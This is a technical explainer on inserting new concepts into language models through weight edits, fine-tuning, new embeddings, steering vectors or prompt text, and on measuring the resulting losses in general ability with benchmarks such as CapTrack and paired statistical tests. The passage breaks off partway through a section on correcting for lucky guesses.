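# What inserting a new concept costs a language model: measuring losses in general ability

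## How concepts are added to a model, and what can be lost

A language model learns words and facts during training, and these stay fixed when training ends. Developers and researchers often want to add something afterwards, such as the name of a new prime minister, a product launched last month, or a made-up idea whose effects they want to study. Concept insertion is any deliberate change that makes a trained model use a fact, word or idea it did not have before. Several techniques can do this, and each can harm the model's general ability, which is its performance on tasks unrelated to the inserted concept, such as arithmetic, reasoning, coding, recalling other facts and following instructions. For example, a model that now names the right prime minister may do arithmetic a little worse. The collateral cost of an insertion is the general ability the model loses, measured against the same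 model before the change.

### Where a concept can go

Most of what a model has learned is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that then stay the same for every input. The model receives text as tokens, which are roughly words or parts of words. For each token, it looks up a vector, called the token's embedding, in one matrix of its weights. The model's layers then transform these vectors in turn. The intermediate results are called activations, and the model computes them anew for each input and does not keep them. The prompt is the text the model receives before it starts to write.

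Suppose someone wants a model to use the invented word "drosket", meaning a footbridge that people can cross only at low tide. Without help, the model splits the word into familiar fragments and guesses its meaning.

A direct weight edit computes a change to a few weight matrices so as to alter one fact or a batch of facts. The best-known recipe is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME treats one weight matrix W in a middle layer as a lookup table: a vector that stands for a subject goes in (the key), and a vector that stands for what the model associates with that subject comes out (the value). For the drosket, ROME runs the model on short texts that end in the word and averages the activations there, which gives the key k\*. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model complete "People can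 cross a drosket only at" with "low tide". Finally it computes the new matrix in a single step:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Here C summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and Λ is a vector scaled so that Ŵk\* equals v\*. The formula gives the matrix that meets this condition while changing the table's other entries least, in squared error. ROME writes one association at a time, so adding the fact that a drosket is a footbridge would need a second edit. A successor, MEMIT, writes many facts at once and spreads them over several layers.

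Fine-tuning resumes training. Someone writes examples about droskets, and gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps to make those examples more probable. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original matrices and, for some of them, trains an addition that is the product of two thin matrices. For a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix, which holds 100 million numbers, a rank-8 LoRA trains only 160,000.

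Training on synthetic documents is a form of fine-tuning in which another language model writes the training texts. It writes a large number of them, and they mention droskets as ordinary things, for example in a council notice with tide times, a travel article, or a quarrel over who repairs the planks. The model under study then trains on these texts, much as it earlier trained on web pages about real bridges.

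"Drosket" can also become its own token in the model's vocabulary. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) adds one new token and trains only its embedding. A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), starts the new embedding as a copy of an unrelated ordinary word's and uses 2,100 training examples for each of its simpler concepts. Those concepts are properties of an answer, such as brevity or flattery, which a user requests by asking for "a [new word] answer", so teaching them is somewhat different from teaching a noun with a definition, like "drosket".

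The operator adds an activation vector (or steering vector) to the model's activations at some layer as the model writes. A common way to obtain the vector is to average the activations on texts about tidal footbridges and subtract the average on similar texts about other things. Adding it pushes the output towards tidal footbridges, but does not by itself attach the idea to the word "drosket".

One can also give a model a new concept by putting a definition in the prompt. A person may type it there, or a retrieval system may add stored facts that match the question. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which compares editing methods, tests a version of this called IKE that supplies demonstrations along with the new fact.

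| Method | When the change is active | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Direct weight edit | Always | Between the two |
| Full fine-tuning | Always | Training-based |
| LoRA | Always, while the addition is attached | Training-based |
| Synthetic documents | Always | Training-based |
| New word embedding | Only when the new word is in the text | Training-based |
| Activation vector | Whenever the operator adds it, whatever the topic | Training-free |
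| Text in context | Only when the prompt contains it | Training-free |

A training-based method changes weights or embeddings by gradient descent on examples. A training-free method leaves the weights alone and acts through the prompt, retrieved text or an added vector. Direct edits fit neither description well. ROME uses gradient descent only to find the vector v\*, and Meng and colleagues point out that this search does not alter the weights. The formula then changes the weights permanently, without an ordinary training run. MEND, a different kind of hybrid introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), trains small helper networks in advance to turn the raw fine-tuning gradient for one example into a more targeted change to the weights.

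The editing literature usually divides methods differently, by whether they modify the model's parameters or preserve them. Yao and colleagues use this division, as do Hsueh, Huang and colleagues (2024) in their survey *Editing the Mind of Giants*. The two divisions do not coincide, because a method can preserve every original weight and still require training. Adding a new word embedding is one example. Another is SERAC, an editing system that sends questions about edited facts to a second model. Yao and colleagues needed more than 36 hours on three graphics processors to train its components.

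For collateral losses, the middle column of the table matters at least as much as the class. If a matrix edited by ROME receives some other key k, such as one from a sentence about harbours, its output changes by Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. This is the drosket correction scaled by how far the harbour key overlaps with the drosket key. The overlap may be tiny, but it need not be zero. With a new embedding, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim note that the frozen model guarantees identical output whenever the new word is absent. Deleting a definition from the prompt likewise restores the original model. Neither guarantee applies when the word or definition is present. The whole answer then depends on it, including parts that have nothing to do with bridges, so a fair test of these methods has to run with the insertion in place.

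### Success, locality and general ability

Insertion success is how well the model recalls and uses the new concept. Editing papers usually split it into reliability (the right answer to the exact question used for the edit) and generalization (the right answer to paraphrases). Yao and colleagues add a stricter measure, portability, which is whether the model also gets the consequences of the edit right. If an edit changes where a man studied from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, the model should also change its answer about which city he lived in as a student. Portability can be much lower than reliability. When the editing method SERAC was applied to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, it answered 90% of the edited questions correctly but only 5.5% of the questions one step removed.

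Locality measures whether facts close to the inserted one, but independent of it, stay the same. Adding the drosket, for example, should not change the model's answers about drawbridges. Hsueh and colleagues give the example of an edit that moves the Louvre from Paris to London, after which the model might also answer "London" in an unrelated context. The usual score is the share of test prompts on which the model's prediction has not changed, so an unchanged wrong answer counts as a success.

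The measured loss depends heavily on which prompts are tested. Mitchell and colleagues sampled unrelated inputs at random, such as a question about which team Messi plays for. Meng and colleagues showed that such a test may detect little of the loss. They fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to insert single facts. Its accuracy on randomly drawn unrelated questions fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. They also tested neighbouring subjects, for which the original answer was still true. The model rated that answer above the inserted one in 78.1% of cases before fine-tuning and 40.4% after. It learned the inserted facts almost perfectly in both experiments, so reporting only that success would not have revealed these losses.

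General ability has to be measured separately from locality. Its tests need not involve the edited facts or their neighbours, and a method that does better on locality can do worse on general ability. In GPT-J experiments by Yao and colleagues, ROME left 93.6% of neighbouring facts unchanged on a standard set of counterfactual edits, while IKE, which only adds text to the prompt, left 35.6% unchanged. But on commonsense reasoning questions, the model scored 75.3 with IKE and 52.1 after ROME.

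### Absolute and relative change

Researchers report losses in two ways. The absolute change is the score after the insertion minus the score before it. The relative change is that difference divided by the score before:

absolute change = after − before

relative change = (after − before) / before

Suppose inserting a concept lowers a model's score from 80 to 76 on a reading test and from 20 to 16 on a hard mathematics test. The absolute change is −4 points on both tests, but the relative change is −5% in reading and −20% in mathematics. The absolute change gives the number of extra failures per hundred questions, and the relative change gives the share of the original score that was lost. Relative change can mislead when the starting score is very low, since a fall from 2 to 1 is a loss of half. A claim that "the model lost 5%" can't be interpreted without knowing which kind of change it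 refers to and what the starting score was.

### Why general ability went untested

Early work on editing considered side effects. In *Editable Neural Networks*, Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) sought to correct a network's mistake on one input without affecting its behaviour on others, a requirement called locality. The later formal definition is stricter and requires the new model to give exactly the old model's output on every input outside the scope of the edit. A model that met this condition would keep its general ability, because identical outputs get identical scores, so a separate test of arithmetic or summarisation would seem redundant.

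Nobody can check every input, so locality tests sample a small number of them, typically short factual questions. An edit can pass such a test and still damage longer or less similar tasks. Damage also had no chance to build up, because researchers usually made one edit, evaluated the model and undid the edit before making the next, as Yao and colleagues describe. Some methods were also meant only for limited uses. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for understanding where models store facts and said it was not intended for large-scale training. They monitored fluency with a statistic that drops when text becomes repetitive, but the automatic measures missed a loss that human readers noticed. The readers judged ROME's text somewhat less fluent than text from a model fine-tuned with a limit on weight changes.

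In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (January 2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli wrote that it was an implicit assumption that an edit leaves a model's ordinary functions unharmed, and that to their knowledge no earlier work had directly measured the effect of editing on downstream tasks. This claim is a little too strong, since Yao and colleagues had published their commonsense-question test the year before. Sinitsin and colleagues had also measured how much a single edit shifted an image classifier's error rate over a whole test set, and found average shifts from 1.8 to 19.4 percentage points depending on the optimisation method. But their test set posed the same classification task as the edits, so it was more a broad check of locality than a test of unrelated skills.

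The charge does describe the field's habits accurately, though. *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (2024), a study of bias in edited models, also says that earlier evaluations mainly measured edit success, specificity (another word for locality) and generalization. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in the same month as Gupta and colleagues' paper, tested edited models on eight unrelated tasks, from grade-school mathematics to summarisation, and found that scores fell as edits accumulated.

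Such losses matter partly because they can make a model less usable. Someone who adds this year's facts to a customer-service model still needs it to follow instructions, but a test of the new facts will not show whether it still does, and a test of old facts may not either. *CapTrack* (2026), a framework for measuring what models forget in later training, starts from the observation that training can change behaviour in ways that users notice but general-knowledge benchmarks miss.

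The other reason is that scientists insert concepts partly to learn how models work, and their conclusions assume that the rest of the model still works normally. Suppose a model with the drosket inserted cannot plan a coastal walk around the tide table. If the insertion damaged planning in general, the model would have failed with any bridge, so its failure is not evidence that inserted facts don't feed into planning.

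A broken model can also pass a test for the new concept. Meng and colleagues tried several editing methods on the false statement that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After an edit with KE, an older method, GPT-2 XL wrote a biography of Curie that degenerated into repeating the word "medicine". An evaluation that only looked for that word would have counted the edit as a success.

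## Which benchmarks reveal a loss: the CapTrack battery

Measuring collateral losses requires choosing which unrelated tasks to test, and losses on other tasks go unnoticed. Lukas Thede and colleagues, most of them at Thomson Reuters, built *CapTrack* to test a broad range of tasks. It combines 28 existing benchmarks (public sets of test items with a scoring rule) and adapts several of them. The benchmarks measure a model's knowledge and reasoning, tendencies such as refusing or writing at length, and how reliably it follows instructions.

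### What the battery contains

The tests form three groups, named CAN, WILL and HOW.

CAN covers what a model can do when the prompt is ideal. The tests include MMLU-Pro (hard multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics word problems) and HumanEval (short Python programs, which count only if they run and pass every check). Other tests measure whether the model can answer from a text it is given and whether it adds claims that the text does not support. Robustness tests measure whether the model still succeeds when the wording, topic or language changes. To test wording, Thede and colleagues had another language model rephrase questions from MMLU-Pro and GSM8K without changing their meaning.

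WILL covers what a model does by default. One metric is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. Another, coverage, is the share of points in a reference answer that also appear in the model's. The group also includes counts, such as reply length and the use of bullet points, tables and emojis. One test cuts the last 100 tokens, including the question, from a long prompt and records whether the model still tries to respond.

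HOW covers how reliably a model follows instructions. In IFEval, each prompt sets requirements that a program can check, and a reply passes only if it meets all of them. Other tests require the model to call software tools with the right arguments, keep to an earlier instruction in a later turn, or cite the correct source. HOW also reuses questions from MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, but requires the output to be in strict JSON, a machine-readable format, and scores only whether a program can read it.

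The grouping separates failures that a single accuracy score would merge. A model that can answer correctly but writes broken JSON loses points in HOW, though not necessarily in CAN, because a judge model compares a multiple-choice answer with the correct one when a script finds no valid option letter in it.

The battery has about 19,300 samples. The listed benchmark subsets add up to 14,541, and the rest may be items that appear more than once in rephrased or reformatted versions. Of the 52 metrics, 14 use a language model, GPT-4o-mini, as judge. The judge makes only narrow decisions, such as whether a text supports one claim, and fixed rules turn these decisions into a score.

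Every result is a relative change from the same model before training. A change counts as "none" if the loss is below 1%, "minor" from 1% to 5%, "moderate" from 5% to 10%, "major" from 10% to 20% and "catastrophic" beyond 20%.

### What legal and medical training cost seven models

Thede and colleagues trained seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical material. They compared instruction tuning with preference optimisation. Instruction tuning trains a model to reproduce a given answer to each prompt. They used 60,000 examples for this, half of them from the legal or medical domain. Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. They used a version called DPO, with 126,000 pairs. DPO compares the probability of each answer with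 its probability under a frozen copy of the original model, which discourages large departures from that model.

The researchers evaluated each resulting model with three random seeds and averaged the scores. The seeds varied only the evaluation, so the averages do not measure how much scores would change if the model were trained again.

The main example is Qwen 3 80B Next, the largest of the seven models. After legal training, its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4% and the length of its replies by 4.3%. If the original model answered 80 of 100 multilingual questions correctly, a relative loss of 16.4% would leave about 67. Yet its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and by 0.7% on IFEval, so a developer who ran only these two well-known tests would conclude that the training had caused no loss.

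The multilingual score comes from mathematics problems in ten languages and reading questions in six. MMLU-Pro and IFEval use English prompts, so neither could detect this loss. The study also measured little benefit to this model from the legal training. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, its score changed by +0.09% after DPO, −0.69% after instruction tuning and −0.79% after both. Thede and colleagues point out that public benchmarks may capture only part of what such training aims to improve. Even so, the example shows that training can cause a large loss in other abilities without a large gain in the target domain.

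Across the models, instruction tuning did far more damage than DPO. When the researchers matched the amount and mix of data, the learning rate and the batch size, the average loss was about 12.7% for instruction tuning and about 2.5% for DPO. The losses from instruction tuning also differed widely between families, as these averages for legal training show:

| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
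| Coverage of the reference answer | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length of replies | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Bullets, tables and emojis | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |
| Following instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |

In the CAN group, scores for parametric knowledge fell by 4.3% in Llama and 11.3% in Gemma. This category also includes mathematics and coding, which accounted for most of the drop, so the figures are not a measure of forgotten facts. Scores for answering from a supplied text and staying faithful to it fell only slightly. The largest loss was in Llama's multilingual robustness, which fell by up to 29.4%, while Gemma's barely changed.

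The largest single loss was in the WILL group. When the question was missing from the prompt, Gemma's rate of trying to respond fell by 54.9% and Llama's by 17.5%. The HOW group lost less overall, although keeping to commitments over several turns fell by 16.6% in Llama and 10.2% in Gemma. The models mostly kept their ability to use tools, with losses mainly on tasks that take several turns. Larger models did not generally lose less than smaller ones, except in citing the right source.

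Some of the losses were easy to undo. When DPO followed instruction tuning, the change in Llama's coverage went from −14.1% to +4.8%, and its loss in following instructions shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%. The likely explanation is that instruction tuning changed what the model did by default and DPO changed it back. The model is unlikely to have forgotten how to follow instructions and then relearned it from preference pairs. Thede and colleagues caution that a recovered score could also come from superficial habits such as padding.

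CapTrack also tested whether the legal material caused the losses. Training on general-purpose data instead gave no consistent improvement, and neither did replay, which mixes general examples into the legal ones. Each helped with some abilities and made others worse. LoRA with a lower rank reduced the losses, but the models also learned less law. Training therefore seems to cause some loss whatever the subject, and a study of one inserted concept has to separate that loss from any effect of the concept itself.

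### The tests in editing papers

Few papers on model editing test anything like this range. In *FABLE*, which presents an editing method for long texts, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work for relying on MMLU alone. MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, has questions from 57 academic subjects. They add five datasets on language understanding and logical reasoning. Their experiments make one edit at a time, so they cannot show damage that builds up over successive edits.

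*ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents another editing method, bases its main-text claims about general ability on three short classification tasks. The model decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative in SST-2, whether a sentence is grammatical in CoLA, and whether two sentences mean the same thing in MRPC. Results for MMLU and two tests of whether one sentence follows from another are in an appendix.

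Short classification tasks are good at detecting collapse. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, models edited with some rival methods fell to nearly zero on all three tasks after 100 edits. Guessing between two options gives about 50%, so these models had most likely stopped producing usable labels, rather than just become bad at judging film reviews. An edited model that keeps its scores within a point or two, as ManiEdit's does, has avoided collapse but may still have become worse at writing code, solving long problems or working in Hindi.

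MMLU is better at revealing a broad loss of knowledge, but it doesn't test open-ended writing, instructions that span several turns, or languages other than English. In the Qwen example, the score on the harder MMLU-Pro rose slightly while multilingual performance fell by a sixth.

Psychologists call this problem construct underrepresentation, meaning that a test leaves out relevant parts of the ability it is supposed to measure. Freiesleben (2026) applies the idea to language models in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, and observes that researchers often choose test data because the data are available. He recommends that they set out how an ability relates to narrower tasks and to neighbouring abilities before they write tests. In the theory of human cognition he uses as an example, reasoning includes continuing a sequence, drawing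 conclusions from premises and planning several steps ahead. A single test of any one of these is too little evidence to claim that an edit left reasoning intact.

*CapTrack* only partly meets this standard. Its reasoning category rests on two benchmarks, one of mathematics problems and one of graduate-level questions. Across the whole battery, 67% of the pairs of measures had a correlation weaker than 0.3, which is good evidence that the tests do not duplicate each other. But *CapTrack* did not state in advance which abilities should rise and fall together, so the correlations cannot confirm that each measure captures the ability it is named after.

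### Recognising an answer and producing one

The format of a test also affects which losses it can reveal. A multiple-choice question puts the correct answer in front of the model, which only has to recognise it. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) studies this difference in pruned models, from which researchers have removed some weights to save memory. It gives the same model questions with and without answer options and compares the losses:

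gap = loss in free answers − loss in multiple choice

Both losses are scaled to how far the score could have fallen. If pruning made the model worse all round, the gap would stay close to zero. A positive gap means the model still recognises answers it can no longer produce by itself.

*CompressionBench* (2026), which tests coding agents that shrink language models, reports a related problem with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text. Perplexity changed little even when some answers became correct and others became incorrect. Some pruned models also wrote repeated or truncated code, a failure that cannot appear in a test where the answer is one letter. Concept insertion may cause a different kind of damage than pruning, but seeing the right answer among the options helps a model however it was damaged, so an insertion study needs at least some tests in which the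 model writes freely.

Knowledge and reasoning tests also differ in sensitivity because a factual question may need only one successful recall, whereas a mathematics problem needs many correct steps in a row. Suppose a problem has ten steps, any error spoils the result, and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time solves about 82% of such problems (0.98¹⁰). If its accuracy per step falls to 96%, it solves about 66%. The same decline would lower the score on a one-step test by only 2 points. This may partly explain why mathematics and code scores fell most in the knowledge-and-skills category.

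*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) finds that models made smaller lose abilities in a similar order across model families, and that the loss of each ability depends largely on its task and format. Predictions from other families had a median error of about 0.12, compared with 0.17 for predictions from the test format alone. After legal training, however, multilingual ability dropped sharply in Llama and hardly at all in Gemma. A short list of sensitive tests drawn from compressed models could therefore miss the main loss in a model that has been trained further.

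### Ceilings and floors

A test has a ceiling effect when it is too easy for the model. A model that can solve much harder problems than the test contains can lose part of that ability and still answer nearly everything correctly. SST-2 comes close to this. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 93.8% on it before editing, so the test could show a large loss but not a subtle one, and it left almost no room to show an improvement.

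A floor effect arises when a score has little room to fall. A small model that solves 2% of competition problems can lose at most two points, however badly an insertion damages it. Multiple-choice tests have a higher floor, because guessing earns points. One can allow for this by measuring the loss against the part of the score that lies above chance:

change above chance = (after − before) / (before − chance)

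If a model's score on a test with two options per question falls from 75% to 65%, the ordinary relative change is −13%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model has gone from 25 points above chance to 15, a loss of 40%. If it lost the ability entirely and guessed every time, the ordinary relative change would be only −33%, compared with −100% on a test with free answers.

The relative scores in *CapTrack* don't adjust for guessing, so its bands can understate a loss. Its test of robustness to new topics uses WinoGrande, with two options per question, and HellaSwag, with four. Llama lost 6.3% on this test after instruction tuning, which counts as moderate. On a two-option test with a starting score of 75%, the same relative loss would be nearly a fifth of the model's accuracy above chance.

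Thede and colleagues acknowledge that relative scoring makes models with higher starting scores look more stable. This could explain part of Qwen's apparent stability, but it can hardly explain a tenfold difference in how much the replies shortened.

### Changes that may not be harm

Many of the largest changes in the study are in how the models respond. Gemma's replies became 39% shorter, which the battery scores as catastrophic forgetting, but a law firm that wants brief, uniform answers might regard this as a success. The test with the missing question is even more ambiguous. Gemma's score fell 54.9% because it refused more often when the prompt contained no question, and declining to guess may be the better response. Thede and colleagues agree that a deployer has to judge such cases, and report that models with large shifts in WILL often kept their abilities in CAN. Collateral cost, as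 defined here, should be reported separately for the three groups, because an overall average mixes lost ability with changed behavior.

A change in style can also affect scores meant to measure something else. In CapTrack's results, reply length, formatting and multi-turn commitment tended to change together, which Thede and colleagues attribute to a shared shift in style. A judge model scores multi-turn commitment by deciding whether later replies respect earlier instructions, and it may mark down short replies for leaving things out. Llama's 16.6% loss in multi-turn commitment could therefore be partly due to its 35.8% loss in reply length. Comparing replies of equal length would help settle this.

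The judge adds some uncertainty. When the researchers repeated the scoring with other judge models, the relative changes varied with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points on average. That is small compared with a loss of 15%, but wider than the whole band for "none". For the 14 judged metrics, whether a change counts as no loss or a minor one therefore depends partly on the choice of judge. Agreement between judges is also weaker evidence than agreement with people, since language models may share preferences. The only human check was a series of manual inspections while the team developed the metrics and prompts.

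Finally, the battery was designed around training on tens of thousands of examples. Adding one concept is a much smaller intervention and may well cause losses under 1%, which fall in the "none" band. Some of the benchmarks are also small (MT-Bench has 80 items), and the bands do not show whether a difference of this size is statistically distinguishable from noise. The battery also does not include facts close to the inserted concept, so a study still needs its own locality test.

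The battery's prompts do not contain the inserted word or its definition, so testers have to add whichever one a method needs in the prompt. If a method uses an activation vector, they have to keep it switched on throughout. With these adjustments, the battery can also test insertions. *CapTrack* suggests using it for knowledge editing, and the MedKIT comparison has applied it to twelve insertion methods.

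## Telling a real loss from noise: controls and statistics

A benchmark score can move by a point or two even when a model's abilities have not changed. To show that inserting a concept reduced a model's general ability, a researcher needs evidence that the score fell by more than chance would explain and that the insertion caused the fall. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) checked for such a loss more carefully than most in *Benchmarking Protein Structure Tokenizers as Generation Targets for Language Models*, but their check does not establish how much ability their models lost.

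### Seven models that learned protein tokens

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a three-dimensional shape. A structure tokenizer converts the shape into a string of codes, one per amino acid. A language model with these codes in its vocabulary can learn to predict a protein's shape by writing the string. Liu and colleagues made eight copies of a model with 9 billion parameters and added the codes of a different tokenizer to each, between 512 and 8,192 new tokens per copy. They then used the same recipe to train each copy on 2 billion tokens of protein tasks and ordinary text.

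This is a far bigger insertion than one new word, but the question about general ability is the same. The researchers tested seven of the copies on 350 MMLU-Pro questions chosen in advance.

| Model | Correct out of 350 | Change (points) | Average length of reasoning (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 271 | | 661 |
| ESM3 | 267 | −1.14 | 360 |
| DPLM-2 | 265 | −1.71 | 371 |
| GCP-VQVAE | 261 | −2.86 | 379 |
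| FoldToken4, level 12 | 258 | −3.71 | 373 |
| FoldToken4, level 10 | 258 | −3.71 | 359 |
| AminoAseed | 258 | −3.71 | 331 |
| ProFiT | 254 | −4.86 | 370 |

Adding the new tokens without training did not change which 271 questions the model got right. After training, all seven copies scored lower than the base model, by 3.1 points on average, and their reasoning was 43 to 50% shorter.

The scores rule out a collapse, but they don't establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the models became terser but not less capable. Every copy did worse than the original, and a model that reasons for half as long may well fail more often on hard questions. However, the seven declines are weaker evidence than seven independent experiments would provide, because all seven comparisons use the same base score. If the base model happened to do unusually well on these 350 questions, all seven copies would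 seem to have declined.

The training loss did not help settle the matter. It measures how badly a model predicts its training text, and for ordinary text it ended between 2.1663 and 2.1695 in all seven copies. The copies' accuracies nevertheless differed by up to 3.7 points, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the loss is useless as a check on general ability. Their argument is only partly convincing, because a gap of 3.7 points on 350 questions could be due to chance, and the copies would then be as similar in ability as their losses indicate. A better reason to distrust the loss is that a model can predict its training text well and still answer exam questions differently from before.

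### Comparing answers question by question

The simplest way to compare two scores is to treat them as separate samples. For 271 and 258 correct answers out of 350, the difference then has a standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in an estimate) of 3.2 points. But the two models answered the same questions, most of which are easy for both or hard for both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired analysis, which takes the difference on each question first and so cancels much of the variation in difficulty.

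The paired analysis depends on flips, which are questions whose answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If b questions are lost and c gained out of n, then:

change = (c − b) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Each question contributes −1, 0 or +1 to the change, and the second formula is the ordinary standard error of the average of these numbers.

Three of the protein models fell from 271 to 258. The difference between b and c is therefore 13, but these totals don't determine either value. If, for illustration, a model lost 33 questions and gained 20, the change is −13/350, or −3.7 points. The standard error is √(53 − 169/350)/350, or about 2.1 points, a third smaller than in the unpaired analysis. The 95% confidence interval is the change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −7.8 to +0.3 points. The result is therefore compatible with no loss, but also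 with a loss twice as large as the one observed.

McNemar's test (1947) uses the same counts. If the insertion caused no net loss, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact version of the test calculates how often 53 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 33 to 20. The probability is 9.8% counting uneven splits in both directions (a two-sided test), and 4.9% counting only those with more losses (a one-sided test). Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use the one-sided version because they only want to detect deterioration. This is legitimate if the researcher chooses it before seeing the results. In this example, the choice determines whether the loss is significant at the usual 5% level.

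Liu and colleagues report an exact McNemar p-value of 0.079 for the two trained copies that differ most, ESM3 and ProFiT. Their scores are 13 questions apart, and the p-value implies that they disagreed on 47 questions, with one copy right on 30 of them and the other on 17. However, this test compares one tokenizer with another, so if both copies had lost ten points, it would show no difference. Measuring the loss in general ability requires comparing each copy with the base model.

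### How many questions a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a loss of a given size. Miller gives a general formula for planning an evaluation. For right-or-wrong answers, a 5% significance level and 80% power, it comes to roughly:

n ≈ 7.85 · d / δ²

Here d is the share of questions that flip and δ is the loss to be detected. The constant, (1.96 + 0.84)², combines the significance level and the power. The formula uses d because it nearly equals the variance of the question-by-question differences when the net change is small. If 10% of questions flip, detecting a loss of 1 point takes about 7,850 questions, and half a point takes four times as many.

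In the example with assumed flips, 53 of 350 answers changed, or 15%. That share is realistic for MMLU-Pro, since Kübler and colleagues found that 15% and 21% of its answers flipped in two compressed versions of Llama-3.1 8B that had become measurably worse. At 15%, a test with 350 questions has 80% power only for losses of about 5.8 points or more, and none of the protein models lost that much. With the full benchmark of 12,032 questions, the detectable loss falls to about 1 point. Detecting a relative loss of 1%, the upper limit of the "none" band in *CapTrack*, would take nearly 20,000 such questions for a model that starts at 77%.

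Leaving out questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong reduces the computation a test needs. Kübler and colleagues ran the unmodified Llama ten times on MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in its answers, and found 5,604 such questions. Dropping them removed almost half the benchmark but kept 2,116 of the 2,472 flips in the more damaged version. Miller suggests asking each question several times and averaging the scores, which lets a test detect smaller differences. In one of his hypothetical examples with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

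Related questions measure a model's ability less precisely than the same number of unrelated ones. MGSM, one of the multilingual tests in *CapTrack*, asks the same mathematics problems in several languages, and a model that fails a problem in German will often fail it in French. When Miller accounted for this overlap, the standard error for an Anthropic model on MGSM was almost twice as large. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, it was three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

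If a researcher tests 52 metrics at the 5% level, two or three will on average show a significant change even when the insertion was harmless. Kübler and colleagues therefore combine the results of several benchmarks into one decision. Their pooled test treats all questions as one large benchmark and works best when a loss is spread across many tasks. Another test takes the task with the most striking drop and calculates how often chance would produce such a drop in at least one task. For a version of Llama-3.1 8B with 8-bit weights, the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21 and the second test 0.014. The loss was apparently concentrated in one task, so it did not show clearly in the overall average.

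### Flips behind a steady average

An average can also stay the same while many individual answers change. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, showed this for quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy changed by at most 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Xu and colleagues had already measured a kind of flip rate in 2021 under the name "label loyalty", as *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes.

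Dutta and colleagues attribute the rough balance between gains and losses of right answers to the model's lower confidence when it is wrong. On MMLU, the gap in probability between the best and second-best option averaged 0.76 when Llama2-70B was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers changed more easily. After 4-bit quantization, 5.0% of its right answers changed and 13.2% of its wrong ones. A changed wrong answer may still be wrong, but the higher rate of change can make up for this. Suppose a model starts with 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones. At these rates it would lose 30 right answers and change 53 wrong ones, and if half of the 53 became right, the score would barely move.

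Dutta and colleagues argue that flips reveal damage that accuracy misses. They had GPT-4 judge longer conversations, and the models with many flips did worse. Kübler and colleagues object that a flip rate cannot by itself show whether a model got worse, because that depends on the balance of losses and gains among the flips. Their data support them. Two quantized versions of Llama-3.1 8B had nearly the same flip rate, 8.7% and 9.0%. The first was as accurate as the original model, but the second had lost 0.8 points, a highly significant drop over about 25,000 questions, because about 54% of its flips were losses.

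For factual knowledge, losses matter even when gains offset them. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) report losses and gains separately because, they point out, knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another. On an arithmetic test, where the problems are much alike, reporting the net change is usually enough.

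### Correcting for lucky guesses

On multiple-choice tests, guessing can change a model's answers between attempts even if its knowledge stays the same. If a model guesses at random between two options, about a quarter of its answers will change from right to wrong on a second attempt, and another quarter from wrong to right. A study that counted every change from right to wrong as forgetting would therefore include answers the model never knew.

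Harmon and colleagues estimate how many flips guessing would cause. They assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of k options at random. Wrong answers then reveal how often it guesses, and the share of questions it gets right by luck is (1 − accuracy)/(k − 1). A lucky loss requires a lucky answer before training and a wrong answer after it:

expected lucky losses = (1 − before)/(k − 1) × (1 − after)

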